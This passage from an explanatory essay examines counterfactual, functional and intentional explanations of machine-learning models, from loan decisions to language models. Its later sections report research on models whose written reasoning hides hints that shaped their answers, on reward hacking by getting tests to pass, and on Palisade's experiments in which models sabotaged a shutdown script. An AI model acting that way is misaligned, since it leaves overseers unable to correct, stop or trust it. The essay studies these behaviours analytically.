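| None | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Higher income | 60 | 20 | 1 | 2.0 |
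| Larger savings | 40 | 60 | 1 | 2.0 |
| No missed payment | 40 | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| More of both | 50 | 40 | 1 | 2.0 |

All four counterfactuals are true and consistent with one another. Each describes a change that would be enough for approval if everything else stayed the same, but none of the changes is necessary, because any of the others would also be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds the same limit in nearly all existing counterfactual methods, which provide a kind of sufficient reason.

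If only income may change and each thousand counts as 1/15 of a unit of distance, the search with *λ* = 1 returns no change, because any raise adds more to the distance than it takes off the first term. With *λ* = 10, it stops at an income of about 57.9, which scores 1.92 and would still lead to a refusal. With *λ* = 100, it reaches 59.8 and a score of 1.99. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep increasing *λ* until the output is close enough to the target.

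The choice of *d* matters much more, since it decides which of the true statements the applicant hears. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it lets income change by more than, say, age before the change counts as large. If the MAD of income is 15 and one missed payment counts as one unit, then the higher income is 20/15 ≈ 1.33 units away and the clean record is only 1, so the bank tells her about the missed payment. If incomes in the bank's data vary more and their MAD is 25, the higher income is 0.8 units away and the bank tells her about her income instead. Neither her file nor the program has changed. (The MAD of missed payments would in fact be zero if most people in the data had none, and then the formula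 would divide by zero, so someone at the bank has to choose a weight by hand.)

Wachter and colleagues showed the effect on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. For each student, they searched for input values that would have given an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, the search tended to change the grade average, because its values cover a much smaller range than the exam scores. The result was a grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search changed the exam scores and not the grade averages, producing statements such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

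For the two Black students in the sample, the search also changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues take this as evidence that the prediction depended on race, but they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

A nearest counterfactual can also be unlike any real case. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier assign a picture to an entirely different class. Wachter and colleagues point out that such an altered picture is a nearest counterfactual, yet it would explain little to anyone. They suspect that these pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close.

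### Knowing the target and getting there

Wachter and colleagues' method changes some variables and holds all the others constant. They compare it to Pearl's interventions rather than to Lewis's account. An applicant who gets a raise also saves more in Lewis's closest world, but her savings stay at 20 in the nearest input.

The difference matters to someone who wants to act on the explanation. Suppose the applicant's savings rise by half of any rise in her income. If her income goes up by Δ, her score goes up by 0.04Δ + 0.02 · 0.5Δ = 0.05Δ. She needs another 0.8, so Δ = 16 is enough, and she can reapply at an income of 56. Her savings will then be 28, and her score will be 2.24 + 0.56 − 0.8 = 2.0. It is still true that an income of 60 would have sufficed with savings unchanged, but if she takes 60 as her target, she will aim for 4,000 more income than she needs.

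Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built their method on examples like this one. "Recourse" is the researchers' word for what a person can do to get a better decision. Instead of the nearest input, they look for the cheapest action, and they treat an action as an intervention in a structural causal model of the applicant's circumstances. They compute its result in three steps:

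1. Infer the background facts about this person. If savings = 0.5 · income + *u*, then savings of 20 on an income of 40 give *u* = 0.
2. Carry out the action by replacing the equation for income with income = 56.
3. Recompute everything that depends on income, which gives savings of 28, and run the program on the result.

Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who changes some features to match a nearest input will, in general, end up with exactly that input only if no other features depend on the ones changed. Effects on other features helped the loan applicant, but they can also hurt. In one of their examples, a farming team learns from an explanation that its rice would have yielded more on higher ground. The team moves the paddy uphill, but it is colder there, so the yield may stay the same.

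They also tried the method on a German credit dataset. The program had classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow 1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest input differed from his only in age, which amounted to advising him to wait six years. The action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 rejected people, the actions from the older methods required on average 39 per cent more effort when the program was a logistic regression and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree.

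Those percentages depend on a measure of effort the researchers chose and on causal equations they estimated from the same data by linear regression. Real applicants might find it harder to borrow less than to wait. The need for a causal model is a deeper problem. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a later proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reports a method that requires only knowledge of which features affect which and offers a high probability of success instead of a guarantee.

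Wachter and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about causes. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to convey to the public, and that a person checking her record for mistakes does not need one. That seems correct for mistakes. If the bank recorded a missed payment by error, correcting the entry won't change her income or savings, so it is right to hold them constant. Correcting an error is also the only way she can use the third counterfactual in the table, because if she really did miss the payment, she can't change that now.

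### What the applicant doesn't hear

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four conditions for counterfactual explanations to be useful. A change in a feature must correspond to something a person can do. The spread of values in the training data must be a fair way to compare changes in different features. The explanation must make sense without considering the rest of the person's life. The model must stay the same over time, give yes-or-no answers, and respond to each feature in only one direction.

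They discuss the first assumption at the greatest length. Suppose the program also uses how long someone has been in their job. A person who hears that a higher income would have been enough may change employers to get one. This resets their length of employment, so the bank may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise at their old job instead, both features improve, so a smaller raise is enough. Karimi and colleagues' method addresses this kind of case, provided that someone has put the relevant connections into the causal model.

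The last assumption is harder to check from outside. An applicant who hears that an income of 60 would have sufficed will naturally assume that 70 would too. She is right if the program uses the weighted sum above, but could be wrong if it uses a neural network, whose output need not keep rising with income. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that such everyday readings are invalid when the boundary between approvals and refusals is complicated, and proposes that each explanation come with an interpretation that is valid for the program in question. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses a related problem by computing combinations of conditions that logically guarantee a different result. These explanations are less general than ones that follow Lewis and Stalnaker's closest worlds exactly, an approach the paper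 gives up because listing all the closest worlds takes too much computation.

Barocas and colleagues also worry that when several explanations are true, the bank has the power to decide which one the applicant gets. A bank that sells savings accounts has a reason to mention her savings. Even an honest choice can hide what she most needs to know. If a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake but the distance measure favours income, the explanation won't reveal the error. This weakens the claim by Wachter and colleagues that counterfactuals help people check their data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people try out a limited number of their own.

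Offering more counterfactuals is the obvious remedy, and Wachter and colleagues themselves recommended giving people a varied set. But Barocas and colleagues reply that enough of them would eventually reveal the program, which companies want to keep secret. The loan example shows how quickly this can happen. According to the table, 20 of income, 40 of savings and one missed payment are worth the same to the program. An applicant who knows that the score is a weighted sum can conclude that the bank approves whenever

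income + 0.5 · savings − 20 · missed payments ≥ 50,

which is the complete rule. A neural network would take many more queries to copy. Still, the conflict between informing applicants and protecting the program is real, and it is hard to see why it should always be settled in the bank's favour.

### Rigging the search

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes how a bank could cheat a fairness audit. The auditor checks whether the explanations given to men and women who were refused loans ask for equally large changes. Slack and colleagues trained programs that pass this audit but respond differently when someone secretly makes a small, fixed alteration to the files of the favoured group. The same explanation method then produces much smaller changes that would lead to approval. In one illustration, the alteration was a half-year change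 to a man's age.

The trick exploits the way methods like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed search for a counterfactual. They start at some point and move in small steps towards lower values of the formula until no small step lowers it further. If the formula has several low points, the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Slack and colleagues shaped the program so that searches from ordinary files end at distant low points, while searches from altered files end at nearby ones. On loan and crime data, the changes required of the favoured group became between 2 and 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy.

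The counterfactuals in these experiments are still true, because anyone who made the recommended changes would get the better result, but they falsely imply that no smaller change would do. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point of the search, letting it change fewer features and using simpler models all made the explanations more robust. Their attack applies only to methods that search step by step. Some other methods use logical solvers and can certify how close their answer is to the nearest possible one, but an auditor would need more than a list of the bank's explanations to run one.

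### From one true statement to understanding

A counterfactual may be true without explaining much. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) argues that a satisfactory explanation needs an equation, or a system of equations, that supports the individual counterfactuals. Woodward likewise holds that an explanation must include a relationship showing how the outcome varies with its causes. "An income of 60 would have sufficed" gives the applicant one point on that relationship. She can't infer from it what would have happened with an income of 50, or whether 60 would still have sufficed if she had missed a second payment.

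The philosopher Sam Baron gave a more favourable answer in 2023. He asked whether counterfactual explanations supply causal information, in Woodward's sense, about the program rather than the economy in which the applicant lives. Changing an entry in the file is an intervention on the program's input, and if the output changes as a result, that entry was among the causes of the refusal. So the statement about income gives her partial causal understanding. Counterfactual methods don't reliably provide full causal understanding, which requires identifying every cause and mistaking nothing else for one. Baron thinks people who want to contest a decision need full understanding, since they have to know whether race or age played any part. He recommends supplementing the counterfactuals with a more systematic search for causes.

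Baron's distinction greatly weakens the objection. A single counterfactual explains why this applicant was refused rather than approved, in the limited way that naming one cause explains an event. She can learn little from it about other applicants or about how the program weighs one feature against another. But if the search for a counterfactual changes more features than it needs to, some of the features it mentions may have made no difference to the decision. Even partial understanding therefore requires an explanation that mentions only features that made a difference.

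How good an explanation is may also depend on what the listener already believes. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) proposes a definition that is modelled on counterfactual explanations but also includes the listener's prior belief in each fact that an explanation could cite. The loan case shows why prior belief might matter. The applicant knows what she earns, so citing her income of 40 tells her nothing new. If she thinks she has never missed a payment, citing the missed payment does tell her something new, and she may take her statements to the bank. Both facts made a difference to the score, but no distance between inputs measures which of them is new to her. Mahon and colleagues use the definition to explain why good explanations of language models' outputs are difficult to produce.

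### Changing a prompt to test a model's account of itself

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer and get fluent reasons. These may be reasons that people commonly give for such an answer, regardless of what made the model produce it. An experimenter can test the explanation with a counterfactual, by changing one thing in the prompt and running the model again. If the answer changes, that thing made a difference, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete at best.

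Turpin and colleagues ran a well-known version in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to the new question, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for choosing (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

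In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. They asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the option and a note that presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. After a correction for answers that change by chance, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

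Chen, Benton and colleagues also tested whether more training would make a model acknowledge hints more often. Rewarding it for correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. In another experiment, they planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. It learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

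The figures cover only one planted influence, on questions that the model could often answer without much written reasoning. A chain of thought can omit a hint while accurately recording other steps, so the figures do not imply that three quarters of what Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote was false. Even a model that always acknowledged the hint might leave out influences that nobody planted. The concern persists in newer work, such as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026), which cites evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of their reasoning.

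Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly defended chains of thought in 2025. Using a hint takes almost no work, so a model can do it without writing about it. When they made the unwanted behaviour so difficult that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning revealed it, and models learned to conceal it only with substantial help. Text that reveals dangerous plans may be enough for someone trying to catch them, even if it doesn't fully explain the model's answer. How reassuring this is depends on the model. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

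Researchers can also ask the model to write the counterfactual. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this in three stages. The model first classifies a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. It then tries to flip the label by changing the text as little as possible. Finally, it classifies the rewritten text. If the label stays the same, the model's account of its own behaviour was wrong.

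Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested several families of models in a similar way and found that the models' later answers often disagreed with the counterfactuals they had produced. Harry Mayne and colleagues (2025) found that models usually proposed changes that flipped their decision but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to propose one that was too small to flip the decision. If a language model had made the loan decision, the first error would be like telling the applicant that she needed an income of 500, and the second like telling her that 45 would have been enough.

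## What does an explanation by function or goal establish?

A loan applicant could know every change to her file that would have reversed the bank's decision and still not know what the score is for. Its function is to predict who will repay. Philosophers were long suspicious of explanations by function because they seem to explain a thing by its effects. For example, we say that a heart beats because this moves the blood around, but the blood moves only after the heart has beaten.

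In the 1950s Ernest Nagel tried to remove the mystery from functional explanations by treating them as derivations from laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* examines this approach as one of two early ones. Such a derivation might run: vertebrates circulate their blood, circulating blood requires a heart, so vertebrates have hearts. The second premise is the weak one, because a mechanical pump can also circulate blood, and most parts with a function have some possible substitute.

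### Two senses of function

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, dropped the assumption that a function has to explain why a part is there. According to *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, his central point was that functional analysis explains what a system can do now by the simpler things its parts can do. A part's function is then whatever it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The heart's function is to pump, relative to the body's capacity to circulate blood. Blood vessels likewise have the function of feeding a tumour, relative to the tumour's capacity to grow. Critics have objected that this definition counts too many things as functions. A defender can answer that the person asking the question chooses the capacity, and a cancer researcher has good reason to choose tumour growth.

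Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that functions depend on history. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Ruth Millikan developed a more detailed historical theory in 1984, which explains functions largely through copying. Hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them to leave descendants with hearts. The explanation runs forward in time, since the pumping of earlier hearts explains the existence of later ones. The historical theory also accounts for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, whereas on Cummins's account it is hard to say what it is failing to do.

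On Cummins's account, the function of an attention head in a language model is what it now contributes to some capacity, such as completing a sentence with the right name. On Wright's and Millikan's accounts, that contribution is the head's function only if training kept or strengthened the head because of it. These accounts can give different answers. The neurons that respond to a single class of objects, which later work found to be harmful leftovers from early training, may once have reduced the network's errors. If so, they have a function in the historical sense but contribute nothing useful today.

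### Taking a capacity apart

Suppose a language model can answer questions such as "What is the currency of the country where Machu Picchu is?" A functional analysis might break this capacity into four simpler ones:

1. Pick out the landmark and the property that the question asks about.
2. Recall which country the landmark is in, here Peru.
3. Recall that property of the country, here its currency, the sol.
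4. Put the result into words.

The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes explanations of this form as flow diagrams, in which one function passes its result to another for further processing.

Functional analyses are easy to produce, so Cummins gave a test of how much they explain. An analysis explains more if its sub-capacities are much simpler than the capacity they explain, if they differ from it in kind, and if much depends on how they are organised. Explaining a model's ability to answer questions by saying that it has a question-answering module fails all three criteria.

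The four steps do well on simplicity but less well on difference in kind, because recalling that Peru uses the sol is still answering a question, though an easier one. Further analysis would have to break recall down into something like matching a name to a stored association.

The organisation reduces how much the model has to store. For a rough estimate, suppose the model can handle 10,000 landmarks in 200 countries, and 20 properties of each country. Storing every combined answer separately would take 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 entries. Storing each landmark's country and each country's properties takes 10,000 + 200 × 20 = 14,000 entries, and the model can produce the combined answers by feeding the result of one recall into the next.

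The two arrangements would also produce different mistakes. A model that works in steps and wrongly places Machu Picchu in Bolivia should give the boliviano as the currency, and its answers about the capital and the flag should also be Bolivia's. If the model had memorised each combination separately, we would have no reason to expect its errors to agree. Consistent errors would therefore support the analysis, though some other series of steps might produce them too. Finding out whether anything inside the network stands for Peru requires tests on its internals, and philosophers disagree about how much the analysis explains before those tests are done.

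### Does training select?

Natural selection requires individuals that vary, offspring that inherit the variations, and variations that affect the number of offspring. Ordinary training meets none of these conditions. It changes a single network that has no offspring, and the algorithm calculates which way to move each parameter, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they help. If functions require copying, as they do in Millikan's central cases, it is doubtful that the parts of a network have functions.

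Wright's formula is easier to satisfy. If a head copies names, and the algorithm strengthened its weights because copying names reduced the error, then the head is there because of what it does. The philosopher Justin Garson has similarly extended the historical theory to cover things that outlast their rivals without reproducing, such as connections between nerve cells. This broader version seems better for neural networks, because the historical theory was supposed to explain why a part is present, and a reduction in error can explain that whether or not anything reproduced.

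Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, comes closer to selection in the biologist's sense. Suppose a model attempts a type of problem by method A 20 per cent of the time and by method B 80 per cent of the time. Method A succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and B in 30 per cent. The developers discard the failures and train the model to imitate its successes. If it reproduces the mixture it now sees, the new share of each method is

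*p′* = *p* · *s* / *s̄*,

where *p* is the old share, *s* the method's success rate and *s̄* the average success rate, here 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.42. The share of A rises to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43 per cent, and another round takes it to about 69. Biologists use the same formula to calculate how common a trait will be in the next generation, with fitness in place of *s*.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) bases its mathematical model of reinforcement learning on a similar idea. It assumes that fine-tuning shifts probability between tasks the AI model can already perform and leaves the tasks themselves unchanged. The paper does not derive this assumption, but it cites experiments that support it.

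Even where training selects, not every trait of the trained model has a function. Blood is red because haemoglobin is red, but natural selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen, not for its colour. A model's habits may be by-products in the same way.

Sometimes it is also unclear what selection favoured. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves past it. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies, so "detecting flies" and "detecting small dark moving things" fit the frog's ancestral successes equally well. Similarly, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes their tests, "writing correct code" and "getting the tests to pass" describe the same rewarded behaviour until the model finds a way to do the second without the first. We can't determine from the history of rewards alone which description to use to predict what the model does next.

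### Marr's three levels

We can try to learn about a model from what developers trained it to do, without identifying the function of any of its parts. The vision neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system takes analysis at three levels. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the computational level concerns which problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical material that carries out the procedure.

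In a shift cipher, for example, the sender replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, such as thirteen. At the computational level, the decoder's problem is to recover the original message. One algorithm counts back thirteen places for every letter, another looks up each letter in a table, and a third uses memorized meanings of whole enciphered words. Any of these could run in a brain or on a chip.

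Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models should be easy to understand on this scheme, because people know how the chips work, wrote the software, and chose the training objective. Yet the models have abilities that nobody predicted from these facts. This is partly because the software specifies the same matrix multiplications for every task. Someone who asks how a model decodes a cipher wants to know the procedure it learned in training, and the software does not contain that procedure.

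### Predicting a model's errors from its training

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues analyzed language models at the computational level. Autoregression here means next-word prediction, the main part of a language model's training. They expected this training to leave traces even in tasks unrelated to predicting text. They took this approach from cognitive science and illustrated it with examples from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year, have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which rely less on buried food. Humans are prone to back pain partly because the mammalian body evolved for life on four legs.

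They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, and worse when the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has only one right answer. They expected improbable inputs to hurt performance too, but less.

Shift ciphers were a good test of the first prediction because counting letters works for all 25 shifts, so we wouldn't expect a person who decodes that way to succeed at only a few of them. People on the internet mostly use shifts of 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift to undo, gave them an example, and asked them to decode 100 sentences at each shift. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences correctly at the three common shifts and under 3 per cent at any other. It scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per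 cent with a shift of 3, but 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results, and one pair served as a useful control:

| Task | More common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Other version | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
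| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order, while the two ways of sorting numbers differ in frequency by a factor of only about 1.5. GPT-4 had trouble sorting words in reverse but not numbers, so the difficulty apparently did not come from sorting backwards.

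To test the second prediction, they kept the shift at 13 and varied the messages. Some were sentences from a news site. In others, they replaced some words with unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and in a third group they also scrambled the word order. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of the scrambled ones.

McCoy and colleagues derived this prediction from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for an input amounts to maximising

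P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the cipher text, and the second how probable the output is as a piece of English. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. But suppose the model is slightly unsure about one letter and, to use invented numbers, the first factor is 0.9 for the correct word, "code", and 0.1 for "come". If "come" is 50 times as likely as "code" in that sentence, the products are in the ratio of 5 to 0.9, and the wrong word gets about 85 per cent of the probability. McCoy and colleagues gave the models sentences in which the correct word was less probable than a similar one, such as "Well, if they don't code, so be it." Both models produced the more probable word more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly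 decode, it sometimes responded with famous quotations, including the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Since the researchers predicted the pattern of errors before looking for it, their account has passed a serious test. They claim only that one case is harder for a model than another, not that GPT-4 literally calculates the two factors. The account also cannot explain how GPT-4 decodes the messages it gets right. GPT-4 may count letters badly or remember enciphered words, and an explanation at the computational level does not distinguish between these.

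Some of the results support the emphasis on next-word prediction less than others do. Almost any learner does better with more practice, whatever its goal, so it would be unsurprising if a system trained for another goal also did worse on rare tasks. The bias towards probable sentences is more distinctive of next-word prediction. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which doesn't fit the explanation because 13 is by far the most common shift in the text that McCoy and colleagues counted. They suggest that the model's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents.

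They could not change what GPT-4 had read, so their evidence about frequency is correlational. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) varies frequency directly in models smaller than GPT-4, by comparing training runs that differ only in how often an added task occurs. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and the larger ones did much better on rare tasks. But frequency was not all that mattered, because the models learned a task less well when the same total number of examples came in clumps with longer gaps between them.

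### What happened with a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1 was another test, because its developers had also used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran several of the earlier tasks on a preview version from September 2024. Its accuracy on the cipher with a shift of 13 ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did far better than GPT-4 but, like GPT-4, was less accurate when the message was less probable.

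The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, but this could have been because o1 scored near the maximum on both. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the messages were less probable, it was also better at decoding a shift of 13 letters than a shift of 12. The gap also appeared in the amount of hidden reasoning. The model formed acronyms from first and second letters almost perfectly, at 100 and 99.9 per cent, but it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters.

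McCoy and colleagues take both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for their approach, since o1's developers optimised it for reasoning and presumably also for next-word prediction. This is partly fair, but an account with two pressures can fit almost any mix of results unless it also predicts how strong each pressure will be. Much more capable models have appeared since 2024, and on tasks they always get right, such an account could be tested only by measuring how much effort they need.

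### The intentional stance

People explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires. For example, someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can take the same attitude to any system, and he called it the intentional stance. In principle, one could predict a chess program's next move from the state of its circuits, which is the physical stance, or from how its programmers designed it, which is the design stance. In practice, it is easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, and look for its best move.

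Dennett held that a system we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and that no deeper fact would make them genuine. He was willing to include even thermostats, as very simple cases. But saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold adds nothing to a description of its switch. The stance is informative only when it lets us predict things that we couldn't predict from a simpler description.

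*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a closely related view, interpretationism, on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views of the world that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The paper also raises the worry that a language model's behaviour may be too disorganised for any set of beliefs and desires to fit it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the worry into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, rounds of the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. On every case they asked for 16 different responses, which included probabilities, verdicts, and decisions about bets or about mistakes with stated costs. Then they asked whether one number per case, *z*, could account for all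 the answers. They read *z* as the model's degree of belief, for instance that the patient has the disease. The probability that the model takes an action such as ordering a test is given by

logit P(action) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *α* and *β* are fixed for each type of question. If *α* is 1.39 and *β* is 2, a model with *z* at one third is equally likely to order the test or not. At 0.6 it orders the test 90 per cent of the time, and at 0.2 only 20 per cent. An observer estimates *z* from some of the model's answers and uses it to predict the rest.

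For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They stayed accurate for new wordings of a decision and for an area the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable. So attributing a belief to a capable model is useful in these settings, though something other than belief could produce the same consistency.

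### Beliefs inside the network

Other researchers look for beliefs among a network's activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability research should aim to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, desiring or having some degree of confidence that it is hot outside. He challenges the field to achieve "thought logging" by building a system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. He also distinguishes currently active attitudes from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A network would encode active attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights.

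Researchers often train a probe to tell true statements from false ones. One early probe trained on positive statements failed when the statements contained a "not", so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes have done better. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that even a successful probe would leave open what kind of state it had found. For example, a lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to be reasonably consistent, so it passes many of the usual tests for belief. But acceptance and belief respond to different changes in circumstances, because acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on the evidence.

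Friedman and Duede conclude that claims about a model's beliefs, desires or intentions need tests of its behaviour in many settings. They would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it has available. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which nobody could discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather. One has to see birds fly before asking what the feathers do. Smolin and Wilder ran a modest version of what Friedman and Duede recommend. They changed the penalties attached to a decision and checked whether the same *z* still worked, although no mistake had real consequences for anyone.

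Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. More behavioural tests are then of limited help, because testers can't easily reproduce the settings that matter most. Friedman and Duede accept that this is a reason to keep studying the model's internals as well, although they expect this to provide the smaller part of the answer.

### Models that interfered with being shut down

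In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems, gave models simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model went on to the next problem. The instructions had told the model to allow the shutdown. Some models sabotaged it, for example by replacing the script that would have carried it out. In an early set of 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied. When Palisade left out that instruction, Claude interfered with the shutdown in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

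Many people attributed the sabotage to a drive for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed instead that the instructions conflicted. The model was told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without being told clearly which came first. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, they found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. When they rewrote the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown had priority, even over finishing the problems, the sabotage disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied whenever they were instructed to shut down after finishing their work.

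The last result is the hardest to explain by self-preservation, because a system that tries to avoid being shut down has as much reason to resist after finishing the work as during it. The written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

Palisade replied with a larger study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), and a later update. In some set-ups, models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an instruction not to interfere. Clearer and more emphatic instructions changed how often models resisted, but some models, particularly Grok 4 and o3, kept interfering even after Palisade revised the set-up to remove the ambiguity. Palisade concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. Models also resisted more when the prompt said that they would never run again after the shutdown. They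 obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Palisade, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority.

In one explanation the models' goal is to stay in operation, and in the other it is to finish the assigned task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiments support the second explanation for the models and prompts they tried. However, the effect of "never run again" is hard to explain by the goal of finishing the task, because the sentence doesn't change whether the model can finish the problems. The effect may reveal some tendency towards self-preservation. It could also come from the dramatic wording, since the models are trained to continue text and fiction is full of machines that resist being switched off.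 GPT-4 similarly drifted into familiar sentences when it decoded a cipher. Neither goal predicts that moving an instruction to the system prompt should make models less obedient. A single goal therefore seems unlikely to explain the results for all the models and wordings.

Palisade also suggested an explanation from training: developers may have inadvertently rewarded models more for getting past obstacles than for following instructions. Getting past obstacles would then be the behaviour's function in Wright's sense. Checking this would require records of which attempts earned rewards during training, which outsiders do not have. An operator who needs to be able to stop a model has a problem whichever explanation is right, but the remedy differs. Clearer instructions might be enough if the model misjudged its priorities, but a tendency that training reinforced could reappear under untested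 wordings.

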